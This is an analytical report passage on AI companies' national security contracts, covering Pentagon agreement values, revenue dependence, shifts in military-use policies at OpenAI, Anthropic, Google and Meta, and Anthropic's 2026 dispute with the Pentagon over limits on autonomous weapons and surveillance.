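According to public records, the Pentagon had committed only about $2 million of OpenAI's $200 million agreement by March 2026. A one-year extension raised the agreement's potential value from $1,999,998 to $1,999,999, according to HigherGov. HigherGov's records for Anthropic (*Other Transaction Agreement HQ08832590014*) and Google (*Other Transaction Agreement HQ08832590013*) show the same starting commitment of $1,999,998, although neither record has changed since August 2025. Anthropic's annual revenue run rate is $47 billion, so it takes in $2 million about every 22 minutes.

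Pentagon technology contracts often have large headline values, but Breaking Defense (2025) noted that many spread the money over several years, sometimes a decade.

The companies also have to do a good deal of work under the contracts. Those that The Intercept obtained require all four companies to brief the Pentagon on their models, forecast risks and take part in simulated crises. OpenAI later agreed to place engineers with military users. If an engineer costs $500,000 a year, $2 million covers four for a year, so the early work may well have lost money.

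In exchange, the companies may receive test datasets, briefings on military missions and the Pentagon's plans for adopting AI. These side benefits (B in the decision rule) could be worth more to a company than its first payment, because a supplier that knows what the Pentagon plans to buy next can prepare for it.

OpenAI's largest known federal payment came from a different contract. In October 2025, US Cyber Command agreed to pay it $3.5 million for a year of "AI platform training", according to HigherGov's *Other Transaction Agreement HB00012690001*. Poulson notes in *OpenAI contract with U.S. Cyber Command went unnoticed* that this was about 75% more than the Pentagon had committed under the $200 million deal. Together the two come to $5.5 million, less than 0.03% of OpenAI's annualized revenue that December.

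Few people noticed the Cyber Command contract because the government's main spending website, USAspending.gov, often omits "other transaction" agreements. In *Federal Information Transparency*, Arkin (2026) told the Senate that the site was missing $77.5 billion of the Pentagon's agreements from fiscal years 2021 to 2025, although they appeared in another federal database. Poulson reports that by early 2026 the public needed a government login to look up the Cyber Command contract in that other database.

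Records of payments to subcontractors are worse. Arkin's office estimated that about 70% of awards in one stage of two small-business research programmes involved a subcontractor or consultant, but it found subcontract information for only 10% of the awards it reviewed. It also found a grant recorded as $1 quintillion. Poulson describes a security researcher who planted two fake $1 subcontracts to OpenAI in the official databases to show it was possible. So a search for a company's name will probably miss some of its government work and could turn up work it never did.

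### Sales that the ceiling leaves out

The ceiling excludes both the later agreements for classified networks and sales through contractors such as Palantir. Those sales can involve heavy use of a model even if their value isn't public. In September 2026, the Pentagon's Emil Michael told Vincent that the department had moved about 90% of its classified work off Anthropic's models, including everything in Palantir's Maven system.

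Sales to civilian agencies add very little for now. The General Services Administration, which negotiates purchases for the rest of the government, announced in August 2025 that OpenAI's ChatGPT would cost $1 per agency (GSA 2025). The next month it offered agencies xAI's Grok for 42 cents each.

Intelligence spending is the largest gap in the public figures. The government publishes the total, which was more than $100 billion in 2024, but not how much each supplier gets. If a single AI company got 1% of the total, it would receive over $1 billion a year, ten times the yearly value of the Pentagon ceiling. There is no public evidence that any AI company gets that much.

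A company's audited accounts can help set an upper limit on its government sales, because they include revenue from secret contracts. Under American accounting rules, a listed company must disclose any customer that provides at least 10% of its sales, and the whole federal government counts as one customer. Sacra reports that no customer provided more than 10% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026. That puts direct federal sales, including any secret contracts, at no more than $3.3 billion for the period. Any single reseller's payments would also be below that limit.

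This is a loose limit, since $3.3 billion is 44 times the Pentagon ceiling for the same nine months. It also covers a year in which Anthropic was losing its Pentagon work, so it is weak evidence about OpenAI or Google. But it does rule out secret government contracts as Anthropic's main source of revenue. OpenAI was preparing its own share sale in mid-2026, and its prospectus would allow the same check.

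### How large a contract would have to be

There is no agreed share of sales at which a supplier becomes dependent, but two companies that plainly rely on government customers give some idea of the scale. Lockheed Martin made 73% of its $71 billion in 2024 sales to the US government, according to its annual report. Most of the rest came from foreign customers, whose weapons purchases usually need US approval, so the US government had influence over nearly all of the company's business. Palantir got 55% of its 2024 revenue from governments, and about 42% from the US government alone.

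The next table shows how much Anthropic would have had to sell to the US government each year to reach those shares, at its run rate of $47 billion.

| Share of sales | Comparison | Government sales needed ($bn a year) | Multiple of the $100 million ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | The threshold for disclosing a customer | 4.7 | 47 |
| 42% | Palantir | 19.7 | 197 |
| 73% | Lockheed Martin | 34.3 | 343 |

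To match Palantir's share, Anthropic would have needed more money than the Pentagon committed to all its prototype agreements in fiscal year 2024. GAO put that total at just over $16 billion.

Contracts of a few billion dollars a year are easier to imagine. OpenAI says it normally charges government customers $15 per user a month. If all three million Pentagon staff had a licence at that price, one supplier would get $540 million a year, about 1% of Anthropic's late-May run rate of $47 billion. But staff who hand long tasks to AI agents use far more computing than people who ask a chatbot questions, and Anthropic's highest-usage individual plan costs $200 a month. At that price, three million users would bring in $7.2 billion a year, or about 15% of the run rate. The Pentagon wants several suppliers, so each would probably get only part of this. Still, sales that are trivial now could become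 important within a few years if the military adopts agents as widely as some businesses have.

A smaller company could become dependent much sooner. Reflection AI, one of the companies in the May 2026 classified agreements, was a start-up that had raised $2 billion the year before, according to SiliconANGLE's *Pentagon inks AI procurement deals with seven companies, leaves out Anthropic* (2026). If such a start-up had sales of $200 million a year, a contract paying $100 million a year would be half its revenue.

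A large company could also become dependent if its civilian sales fell. Anthropic had promised to pay $69.8 billion for computing and other purchases in the year after September 2026. The Pentagon's $100 million a year would cover about twelve hours of that. While civilian sales are growing, the company doesn't need the money. If sales fell sharply, it couldn't easily cut those payments, and a government willing to spend several billion dollars would have much more influence. Planet Labs went through a mild version of this when its commercial sales shrank.

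A division can also depend on government contracts even when the company as a whole doesn't. Google Public Sector exists to sell to governments and universities, so its managers' budgets and careers depend on keeping those customers happy. That gives them a reason to argue for looser limits, even if the money makes no difference to Alphabet. How much this matters depends on who makes the final decision, and a chief executive may give little attention to a contract worth 0.03% of sales.

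### What government money does to companies

Economists have studied companies that get a much larger share of their revenue from government than the AI companies do. In *Mini West Virginias*, Lauren Cohen and Christopher Malloy used the 10% disclosure rule to identify listed American companies with the government as a major customer. These companies invested less in equipment and research than others, and their sales later grew more slowly.

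If the same were true of AI, a company that came to depend on the Pentagon might fall behind the frontier. But cause and effect are hard to separate, because a company with poor prospects elsewhere has more reason to look for government work. Anthropic is also below the 10% threshold, so the study is a warning about where drift could lead but offers little evidence about where Anthropic is now.

The kind of contract matters too. In *Opening up Military Innovation* (2021), Sabrina Howell and colleagues studied the Air Force's research awards to small firms. In some competitions the Air Force specified the technology it wanted, while in others firms could propose anything they thought it might use. The researchers compared firms that scored just above the cut-off for an award with firms that scored just below it. These firms should be similar apart from the award, so a later difference is probably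 due to winning.

Winning an open competition, in which firms proposed their own ideas, raised a firm's chance of getting venture capital within two years by about five percentage points, a large effect because few firms got any. It also made the firm more likely to win other Pentagon contracts. Winning a competition in which the military specified what it wanted had neither effect, but it made the firm more likely to win further awards from the same military research programme.

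The AI agreements of 2025 look more like the open kind. The Pentagon asked for prototypes of "frontier AI capabilities" across a wide range of work, and the companies already had products to sell elsewhere. Later amendments added specific deliverables, and if that continues, the work could become more like the specified kind. But a result from small firms with awards of at most a few hundred thousand dollars may not apply to companies worth hundreds of billions.

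Enrico Moretti, Claudia Steinwender and John Van Reenen examined the broader question of whether government research money replaces private research or adds to it in *The Intellectual Spoils of War?* (2019). They used data on industries in rich countries and on individual French firms. Governments may give money to industries that are already growing, so a simple comparison would mislead. They therefore used changes in national defence research budgets, which often follow wars and elections, and predicted each industry's gain based on its usual share of that money. When government-funded research in an industry rose by 10%, privately funded research rose by roughly 5%.

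This finding suggests that military money doesn't have to push out civilian work, which should partly reassure anyone who expects the Pentagon to take over AI research. However, in a newer paper, *The Returns to Government R&D* (2023), Andrew Fieldhouse and Karel Mertens found that American productivity rose after increases in civilian research budgets, but they found no clear gain from defence research.

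The 5% figure shouldn't be applied to Anthropic. The company spent $9.9 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 alone, and a rise from nothing to $2 million of government money can't be meaningfully expressed as a percentage increase. More importantly, these studies measured investment, growth and productivity, so they can't show whether government money leads a supplier to loosen its limits on what customers may do.

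### Can revenue explain the drift?

Revenue from the current contracts almost certainly can't explain the companies' move into national security work. OpenAI dropped its ban on military use well before it had a Pentagon contract, and the companies have since offered their models to agencies for almost nothing. During its dispute with the Pentagon, Anthropic offered to keep supplying the military at "nominal cost" while the department found a replacement. Anthropic wasn't short of money either, since Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calculates that it still had $131 billion of the $141 billion it had raised.

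Anthropic also earns much more from customers who break its rules than the Pentagon could pay it under the contract ceiling. According to Sacra, Anthropic estimated that customers violating its usage policy or commercial terms provided 5% to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026. That is $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion, at least twenty times the Pentagon maximum for the same period.

The revenue argument is stronger when it includes future sales. Google's sales team hoped Project Maven would grow into a much larger business. An AI company might reason that a small prototype has a 10% chance of leading to $5 billion a year in sales. The expected value would be $500 million a year, enough to justify some unprofitable early work and free licences. This could explain why companies enter national security work so readily. It could also explain why they loosen their limits, if they believe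 the largest contracts will go only to suppliers that have none.

The hope of large enough future revenue could explain almost any behaviour, which makes the argument hard to test. One test is whether companies raise their prices or cut back their defence work if the large orders haven't come after a few years. A company that keeps supplying the military cheaply probably has another reason to stay.

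The possible losses from refusing are much larger than the value of the current contracts. According to The Next Web, Anthropic has said the Pentagon's decision to label it a supply chain risk could endanger billions of dollars of revenue. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company warns in its prospectus that customers may delay purchases, buy nothing or demand extra protection in their contracts. A loss of even $1 billion a year would be ten times the most the original agreement could have paid.

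## Which AI companies do military work, and on what terms

Every American company that trains a leading general-purpose model has made it available for national security work. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta once had rules against some or all of that work, but have since removed them or made exceptions.

The table covers companies that train their own models, whether or not they are on the Pentagon's list of suppliers. It omits Amazon and Nvidia, which train models but earn far more from cloud computing and chips. It includes two borderline cases, Microsoft and Reflection AI. Microsoft mostly sells OpenAI's models. Reflection AI had not publicly released a model by July 2026, according to a letter to Hegseth from the Democratic senator Elizabeth Warren (2026).

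| Company | First known rule on military use | Changes to the rule | First known defence or intelligence work | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Ban on "weapons development" and "military and warfare" | January 2024: military ban removed, weapons ban kept. July 2026: targeting and offensive operations possible, with conditions | Cybersecurity work with DARPA, by January 2024 | Agreement for classified networks; on GenAI.mil |
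| Anthropic | Ban on making weapons and on "battlefield management applications" (2024 policy) | June 2024: exceptions for foreign intelligence analysis. October 2025: more exceptions reportedly planned | Claude offered to intelligence agencies, June 2024 | Losing its classified work; in court against the Pentagon |
| Google | 2018: no weapons, and no surveillance that violates international norms | February 2025: both bans removed | Keyhole's intelligence customers, 2004; Project Maven, 2017 | Agreement for classified networks; on GenAI.mil |
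| Meta | 2023: Llama's licence bars military use | November 2024: exception for American agencies and their contractors | Llama opened to those users, November 2024 | Not among the eight companies of May 2026 |
| xAI | No known ban | None | Pentagon agreement, July 2025 | Agreement for classified networks, through SpaceX; on GenAI.mil |
| Microsoft | No known ban | None | Decades of software sales | Agreement for classified networks |
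| Reflection | No known rule | None | Agreement for classified networks, May 2026 | The same |

### How OpenAI's ban shrank

When OpenAI removed its ban on "military and warfare" in January 2024, it was already doing work that the ban might have covered. According to Army Technology, a spokesperson said it was unclear whether the old policy allowed the company's work with DARPA on securing open-source software. The ban may also have had little effect. In 2023, OpenAI declined to tell The Intercept whether it would enforce the ban, and military staff already seemed to be using custom versions of ChatGPT for paperwork.

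The rule that replaced the ban was still fairly strict. In January, OpenAI's spokesperson said that nobody, including the military, could use its technology to develop weapons, injure people or destroy property. That December, OpenAI partnered with Anduril, a weapons maker, to improve systems that detect and stop hostile drones. Read literally, the January statement would have ruled out this project, because a drone is property. OpenAI presented the work as defensive, and few military uses are more sympathetic than protecting soldiers from drones.

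By July 2026 OpenAI had stopped separating defence from offence, arguing in its new principles for national security work that the same capability can be either, depending on its purpose and context. The principles don't categorically exclude offensive operations or help with targeting, though targeting gets extra scrutiny. OpenAI still refuses to support mass domestic surveillance, or decisions to use force without "appropriate human judgment". That judgment doesn't require a human to approve each action. It can be enough for people to make an informed decision about the type of target, the area, the duration and the other constraints on a system. A drone that picks its own targets within those limits might therefore meet this standard. OpenAI went from a written ban on all military use to this position in two and a half years.

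### Exceptions at Anthropic and Meta

Anthropic kept its public rules and made exceptions in contracts. Its *Usage Policy* (2024) let the company write different restrictions for selected government customers if it judged the safeguards adequate. *Expanding Access to Claude for Government* described the first exceptions, which let agencies use Claude for legally authorised foreign intelligence analysis, such as uncovering sabotage campaigns or warning of possible military action. The bans on weapons, disinformation, censorship and malicious cyber operations still applied.

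In November 2024 Anthropic joined Palantir and Amazon to offer Claude on a system cleared for secret data, as Axios' *Anthropic, Palantir, Amazon team up on defense AI* (2024) reported. In June 2025 Anthropic introduced Claude Gov, which agencies were already using on classified systems. According to Anthropic's *Claude Gov models for U.S. national security customers* (2025), these models "refuse less when engaging with classified information". The reason may be benign: an ordinary model might decline to summarise a document marked secret because it looks like a leak, which would make the model useless to an analyst whose job is reading such documents.

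In October 2025, a source told Axios' *Scoop* (2025) that Anthropic was planning four more changes. Agencies would be able to use Claude for cyber operations with a human in the loop, rather than only for analysing threats. Claude would be allowed to make recommendations about foreign intelligence as well as analyse it, and to produce war games and training materials. Customers would also get a protected environment for testing future uses. Two months into 2026, Anthropic refused to give up its limits on mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, although its record to the end of 2025 had suggested that it would keep loosening its limits.

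Meta banned military use in the licence for Llama, its family of models that anyone can download. In November 2024, the same month as Anthropic's deal with Palantir, Meta made an exception for American national security agencies and their contractors. Days earlier, Reuters had reported that researchers linked to China's army had built a military tool on Llama. The licence prohibited this, but Meta couldn't switch off a model running on somebody else's computers, so the ban had mainly restrained people who chose to follow it, such as American defence contractors.

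xAI had no ban to drop. Its July 2025 agreement came soon after its chatbot, Grok, had made antisemitic comments and called itself "MechaHitler", as Albon (2025), in *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI*, noted. Microsoft had settled the question years before. In 2018 its president, Brad Smith, wrote that the company wanted the people who defend the country to have its best technology, and that leaving the market would cost it a voice in how the military used AI.

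### What "any lawful use" changes

The January 2026 strategy memo that ordered "any lawful use" terms also directed the Pentagon to use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". According to Defense One (2026), AI would then have to meet only the legal standard that the Pentagon applies to force in general. The memo's deadline for the new contract terms was July 8.

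Suppose an intelligence officer wants to search the phone-location records of ten million Americans, which the Pentagon has bought from a data broker. If the model's usage policy bans mass surveillance, the company can refuse. Under "any lawful use" terms, it can refuse only if the search is illegal, and government lawyers, who will judge that first, may well decide it is legal. Warren writes that the Pentagon regularly acquires commercial datasets that include Americans' personal data, and that no law prohibits it from using lethal autonomous weapons. So the law leaves a good deal of room for mass surveillance and lethal autonomous weapons, the two uses that companies have most wanted to rule out.

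There is a reasonable argument for the Pentagon's position. An army with eight suppliers and eight sets of rules would have to work out which model it could use for each job, perhaps during a battle. Nobody elected the suppliers, and the army's other contractors don't choose its targets. The argument is weaker when the technology is newer than the law, because "lawful" can then permit many uses.

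In June 2026 the president went beyond the January memo's concern with written restrictions and also addressed companies' technical control over their systems. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) orders agencies to make sure that no company can prevent the use of an AI system that American forces depend on, or disable or degrade it. Companies also need approval before they make material changes to such a system. As far as the law permits, agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly violate this policy, including their work as subcontractors. An agency can grant an exception for up to a year.

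### The agreement OpenAI signed

On February 27, 2026, shortly after the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, OpenAI announced an agreement to deploy its AI on the Pentagon's classified networks. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lists three prohibited uses of the company's technology: mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" scores. OpenAI claims that the agreement has more guardrails than any earlier one for classified AI, including Anthropic's.

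The contract language OpenAI published is narrower than that list. It allows "all lawful purposes" and bars the model from independently directing autonomous weapons only where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". If none of the three requires human control, the clause doesn't prohibit this use. The Pentagon writes its own policy, so it could in principle narrow the limit on its own.

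OpenAI answers that the contract refers to the laws and policies as they stood when it signed, so later changes can't loosen it. The published text only partly supports this. It gives a date for the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons in a sentence about testing, but the clause on human control has no date. This could matter soon, because the June memorandum told the Pentagon to update that directive within 90 days.

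The original surveillance clause had a similar weakness. It banned "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information "as consistent with these authorities", meaning existing law. Transformer's *OpenAI’s Pentagon red lines are a mirage* called OpenAI's claim about surveillance "misleading at best". Within days, OpenAI and the Pentagon added language that bans intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, including surveillance that uses data the government has bought. The Pentagon also affirmed that the National Security Agency and its other intelligence agencies would need a new agreement to use the service.

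These additions are an improvement because they seem to rule out the search of ten million phone records even if it is legal. They don't settle what happens when a search for a foreign suspect sweeps in many Americans, because the new clause covers "deliberate" tracking. Warren has asked the Pentagon whether its agreements allow incidental tracking.

Besides the wording, OpenAI relies on running the model only in the cloud, keeping control of the safety software around it, and having its own cleared engineers work with the government. It says this lets it check for itself that nobody crosses the limits, which no usage policy could do alone. It also argues that a cloud model can't power fully autonomous weapons, because they need a model on board. That is a good argument about a drone that has to keep working when the enemy jams its radio, but it is less convincing about one with a reliable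 connection, which could take instructions from a data centre.

The June memorandum also makes it harder to rely on OpenAI's control over its safety software. If that software blocked a request during an operation, an official could say that a company had prevented the use of a system soldiers depended on. OpenAI's *Our approach to government and national security partnerships* (2026), published a month later, says that the three limits still apply. Neither side has explained publicly how it would settle such a conflict. The Intercept (2026) warned readers not to expect any proof that the limits work, and outsiders still have none.

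### Eight suppliers, undisclosed terms

On May 1, 2026, the Pentagon announced agreements to put AI on its classified networks for "lawful operational use". DW counted seven companies, and the Pentagon's page now lists eight: SpaceX (which owns xAI), OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle.

Warren complained two months later that the Pentagon had disclosed nothing else of substance about the terms. She asked whether all eight had signed the same language, and whether any had received terms the Pentagon had not offered to Anthropic. Without those answers, outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI's limits are typical, unusually strict or unusually loose. She also cited a New York Times report that officials hoped the new deals would push Anthropic to drop its objections. If so, the Pentagon was using one supplier's consent to press another, as the buyer does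 in the Calder and Marlow example.

The unclassified portal, GenAI.mil, began with only Google's Gemini, though officials said that Claude, ChatGPT and Grok would follow. ChatGPT and Grok arrived on August 31, 2026, but the dispute with Anthropic kept Claude off the portal. Vincent reported that the portal's version of ChatGPT is for unclassified planning, policy, logistics and administration, including tasks such as filling out travel forms.

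On the classified side, Palantir's Maven system had dropped Claude months earlier. Emil Michael told Vincent that its users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" than Claude and found Grok much faster than either. He was one of the officials in the dispute, so he had an incentive to praise the replacements. Still, the military moved most of its classified work to other models in about six months, which suggests that other suppliers could be replaced about as quickly.

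### The companies' case for doing the work

The companies' main argument is that democracies should lead in AI. The best version is in OpenAI's July 2026 principles, under the slogan "Democratic accountability requires democratic capacity". OpenAI argues that AI will make governments more powerful, so institutions that voters can remove should decide how governments may use it, rather than dictators or a handful of executives. Those institutions can't govern a technology they don't have or understand, and they can't defend their countries without it against states that have it. A company that refuses to supply a democracy therefore leaves that country weaker without keeping AI out of war, and makes a decision about national defence that nobody elected it to make.

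An AI company that refuses military work may not keep AI out of a democracy's army, because a less careful company will take the contract. The Pentagon's quick replacement of Claude supports this.

This is a strong argument for doing military work, but it would be a poor one for accepting "any lawful use" terms, because an army can still defend a country under a contract that bans mass surveillance of its citizens. Deferring to democracy also doesn't always mean deferring to voters, because officials decide where Congress hasn't passed a law. OpenAI accepts part of this point, since it supports legislation on domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons.

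OpenAI's principles also allow for work with allies that "may not fit neatly within a democracy-based framework", where strategic alignment may matter. A critic could fairly say that the principle is then partly about whether a country is on America's side.

One test, from economic theory, of whether companies believe the democratic argument is whether they turn away profitable customers in hostile countries even when the sale is legal. Anthropic did this in September 2025, when it cut off companies under majority Chinese ownership wherever they were based. An executive told the Financial Times that this would cost revenue in the low hundreds of millions of dollars, a range similar to the $200 million ceiling of its Pentagon agreement. Anthropic also worries about Chinese rivals copying its models, so its motive may have been mixed, but giving up the revenue is better evidence of sincerity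 than a press release. Anthropic later refused the Pentagon's terms, so believing the democratic argument evidently doesn't commit a company to accepting whatever a democratic government asks for.

### Generals on boards and executives in uniform

Several people have held roles in both national security and AI companies. Paul Nakasone, a retired general who had led the National Security Agency, joined OpenAI's board in June 2024. A year later, Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank, became a trustee of the body that elects some of Anthropic's directors. That same month, the Army Reserve made four people lieutenant colonels: Meta's technology chief, Andrew Bosworth; OpenAI's product chief, Kevin Weil; Palantir's technology chief; and a former OpenAI research chief. The June 2026 memorandum includes a plan for a larger group, an "AI National Security Strategic Reserve" of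 outside experts whom the government can call on.

These appointments look more like a result of the companies' interest in defence than its cause. Nakasone joined OpenAI's board five months after the company dropped its military ban, so he can't have caused that change as a director. Weil's commission came three days before OpenAI's $200 million agreement, but the Pentagon takes longer than that to arrange such an agreement. The ties could still matter later, because a director who has spent a career in intelligence may find an agency's request more reasonable than an AI researcher would, though Anthropic's ties did not stop it from refusing.

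### Mistral, Cohere and the Chinese developers

The American companies all face the same customer, so we can't tell from them whether drift is specific to the United States. Developers abroad are the closest thing to a control group. The evidence on them varies widely in quality, so the table separates what is on the record from what is alleged or unknown.

| Developer | On the record | Alleged or unknown |
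|---|---|---|
| Mistral (France) | Framework agreement with the French armed forces ministry; partnership with the defence company Helsing | How the forces use its models |
| Cohere (Canada) | Partnership with Palantir; agreement with Canada's government on AI in public services | Whether any of Palantir's military customers use its models |
| DeepSeek (China) | Chinese military tenders that name its models | A US official's claim that the company willingly helps China's armed forces and spies |
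| Alibaba (China) | At least one military tender that names its Qwen models | A White House memo's claim that it helps the Chinese military against American targets, which Alibaba denies |
| Zhipu (China) | On the US export blacklist since January 2025 | The stated ground, that it advances China's military modernisation, which Zhipu disputes |

Mistral's case shows that a frontier developer can enter defence work quickly without Pentagon money, a supply chain risk designation or pressure from Hegseth. It released its first model in September 2023 and announced a partnership with Helsing, which makes military drones and software, in February 2025. In January 2026 the French ministry announced the framework agreement, which opens Mistral's models to the armed forces and related public research bodies, on infrastructure under French control. There is no sign that France threatened the company.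 A government that wants to rely less on American technology has few other suppliers to choose from, and Mistral markets itself on that independence. Mistral had no well-known ban on military use to drop, so its case is not evidence about whether companies loosen their restrictions.

Chinese companies are a poor comparison because they have much less freedom to refuse military work. Under its military-civil fusion strategy, the state encourages civilian companies and the armed forces to share technology, and a 2017 law requires organisations to support intelligence work. The strategy and the law show only that the state could ask a developer to work for the military, though American officials sometimes treat them as proof that every Chinese developer already does.

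The procurement records are better evidence, but they show what the buyer wanted, not what DeepSeek agreed to. Reuters found a dozen tenders from Chinese military bodies in 2025 that mentioned DeepSeek. Anyone can download DeepSeek's models, so a contractor could win such a tender and install the model without contacting the company. The researchers who built a military tool on Llama used Meta's model in much the same way, which doesn't mean that Meta works for China's army. A military can use a downloadable model even if its developer never decided to do military work.

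### How common drift is, and how fast

Leaving out Reflection, all six American companies in the table have entered national security work. Google and Microsoft had military or intelligence customers before they had frontier models. The other four made their first known deal to supply a model for such work between about fifteen months and two years after their first widely available model, if ChatGPT counts as OpenAI's first. Counting from GPT-3 in 2020, OpenAI took about four and a half years. Either way, all of them entered within the five-year limit that seemed fair for the strict claim.

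No developer with a publicly known frontier model has clearly stayed out of military work. Meta comes closest among American developers because it is not in the May 2026 agreements, but it had already opened Llama to the military. Safe Superintelligence, which OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever co-founded in 2024, has no known defence customers, but it planned to release nothing until it had built superintelligence, so it may have had nothing to sell. Some smaller Chinese developers have no documented military contracts, though armies keep much of what they buy secret.

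All four companies that had restrictions on military use have loosened them, though to very different extents. Google removed its bans entirely, while Anthropic made limited exceptions and then refused to go further. Few of these companies depend on the Pentagon, because its agreements are worth so little to most of them.

All six companies entered military work, but they influenced one another, so this is much weaker evidence of an inevitable drift than six independent decisions would be. They watched each other, hired from each other and dealt with the same customer, and most of the new entrants signed up within about a year of each other. If each company had decided independently, with an even chance of entering, the chance of all six doing so would have been 1 in 64.

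Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI all made deals to supply their models for national security work before Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025, so his administration's threats can't have caused those deals. President Biden was encouraging the work at the time. When he issued a memorandum on AI and national security in October 2024, OpenAI (2024) published its own approach the same day, calling for democracies to lead. The demand for "any lawful use" terms came more than a year later. Patriotism, rivalry and the hope of larger contracts would each have produced a rush of companies into defence work in late 2024, so counting the companies that joined doesn't show which motives mattered.

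## What happened when Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms

In February 2026 the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic let it use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic insisted on keeping its limits on fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans, and lost its military work. OpenAI and xAI signed agreements with the Pentagon. This is the nearest thing to a natural experiment on whether AI companies drift into national security work, because companies with similar products faced the same customer in the same month and responded differently. But Anthropic chose to refuse, perhaps because it expected to survive, whereas a real experiment would have picked the refusing company at random.

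### From agreement to ultimatum

Anthropic was already supplying the Pentagon through Palantir when it signed its own agreement, worth up to $200 million, in July 2025. Its rules for government customers then banned both uses. According to Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), the Pentagon did not object until that September, when the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil and officials first insisted on "all lawful uses". This is roughly what the theory of hold-up predicts, since the Pentagon asked for more after Anthropic had built special models and gone through 18 months of vetting for a top-secret clearance.

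Hegseth's January memo extended the demand to every AI supplier. On February 24 he met Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. By Anthropic's account, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and gave the company until February 27 to accept. If it refused, the Pentagon would either designate it a supply chain risk, which would bar its products from certain federal work, or commandeer Claude under the Defense Production Act. The Pentagon also sent new contract language, which Anthropic said "made virtually no progress" on the two limits (Fortune, 2026). Amodei refused on February 26.

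The next day, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately. About an hour later, Hegseth posted that he was directing the Pentagon to designate the company a supply chain risk, and that no military contractor, supplier or partner could conduct "any commercial activity" with it. In the same post, he required Anthropic to keep serving the military for up to six months. The US and Israel attacked Iran the day after that, and Central Command reportedly used Claude in the bombing.

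The two sides kept talking, and on March 4 the Pentagon's chief negotiator, Emil Michael, emailed Amodei, "I think we are very close here." Later that day Anthropic received formal notice of the designations, which Hegseth had made under two laws. On March 6 the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered officials to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

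On June 15 the Pentagon announced that it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI workflows off Anthropic's models (Roytburg, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO pitch has a new problem*). The Pentagon's own 180-day deadline passed on September 2, and nine days later Vincent reported that about a tenth of the classified work still had to move.

### Anthropic's argument

Anthropic gave a different reason for each limit. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) objected to weapons that select and attack targets without a human because today's models are not reliable enough for this. He said Anthropic had offered to help the Pentagon improve their reliability, and that the Pentagon had not accepted. He did not oppose autonomous weapons on principle. He called the partly autonomous ones in Ukraine vital, and thought fully autonomous ones might one day be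 critical too.

Suppose a model picks the wrong target once in 200 attempts. A person who checks each choice may catch most of the errors. If the military removes that person and lets the model direct 10,000 strikes, about 50 will hit the wrong target, possibly before anyone notices a pattern.

Amodei's argument against surveillance was about rights. The government can buy records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. Each record may reveal little, and no agency has enough analysts to study everyone's records. A powerful model could combine them into a detailed picture of each person's life, for everyone in the country. Amodei argued that such surveillance is legal only because the law hasn't caught up with AI.

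Anthropic also argued that the limits had not hindered the military so far, since Amodei knew of no operation they had obstructed. It accepted that the Pentagon could choose another supplier and offered to help it switch.

### The Pentagon's argument

According to DW, Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said the military had no interest in autonomous weapons without human involvement or in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal. So the dispute was more about who should decide how the military uses AI than about what it planned to do. Voters elect the Congress that writes the laws and can remove a president, but they have no such control over Anthropic.

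That matters because both limits have borderline cases. Suppose fifty drones are approaching a warship, and its crew wants a model to direct the guns faster than anyone can approve each shot. The captain needs to know whether this counts as a fully autonomous weapon, and can't wait for a company's lawyers to answer. Thayer (2026) argues more generally, in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but that a supplier that keeps control over lawful uses of a critical technology creates uncertainty in military operations.

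The Pentagon also argued that the restrictions could make an operation fail. Judge Gregory Katsas, who ruled for the Pentagon in September, wrote of the "deeply sobering prospect of overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly", according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). In an internal memo, Michael accused Anthropic of seeking an "operational veto" and warned that the company might disable Claude or secretly alter it during a war.

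Anthropic has a good answer to the charge of sabotage. The company says it can't see, change or switch off Claude once the model is running on a classified system, and that the government tests every version first. It adds that a real saboteur would have signed the contract quietly. But this doesn't fully answer the worry about unexpected refusals. Anthropic also builds safeguards into Claude itself (Fortune, 2026), and a model trained to refuse certain requests can refuse others by mistake, even if Anthropic does nothing. Testing will catch some of these cases, but probably not all.

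Anthropic's answer is also awkward because, if the company couldn't see how the military used Claude, it couldn't check whether the military was keeping to the limits. The two sides were therefore fighting largely over a written promise. Such a promise still has some value, because officials who broke it would know they were breaking a contract, and a colleague might object or tell a journalist.

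The Pentagon's arguments are good reasons to buy from another company, which Anthropic never disputed. They are much weaker reasons to stop defence contractors from using Claude in Pentagon work, and they don't come close to justifying a ban on all commerce with Anthropic. Judges have disagreed about whether the designations were legal, and Anthropic's request for a rehearing was still pending on November 20 (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

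### How rivals responded

xAI had a deal to put Grok on classified systems by February 23, the day before Hegseth's ultimatum, according to a news report that Warren cites. OpenAI announced its own deal on the night of February 27 (Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Reaches Agreement With Pentagon to Deploy AI Models* (2026)), within hours of Hegseth's post. As in the Calder and Marlow example, one company kept its limits and others took the business.

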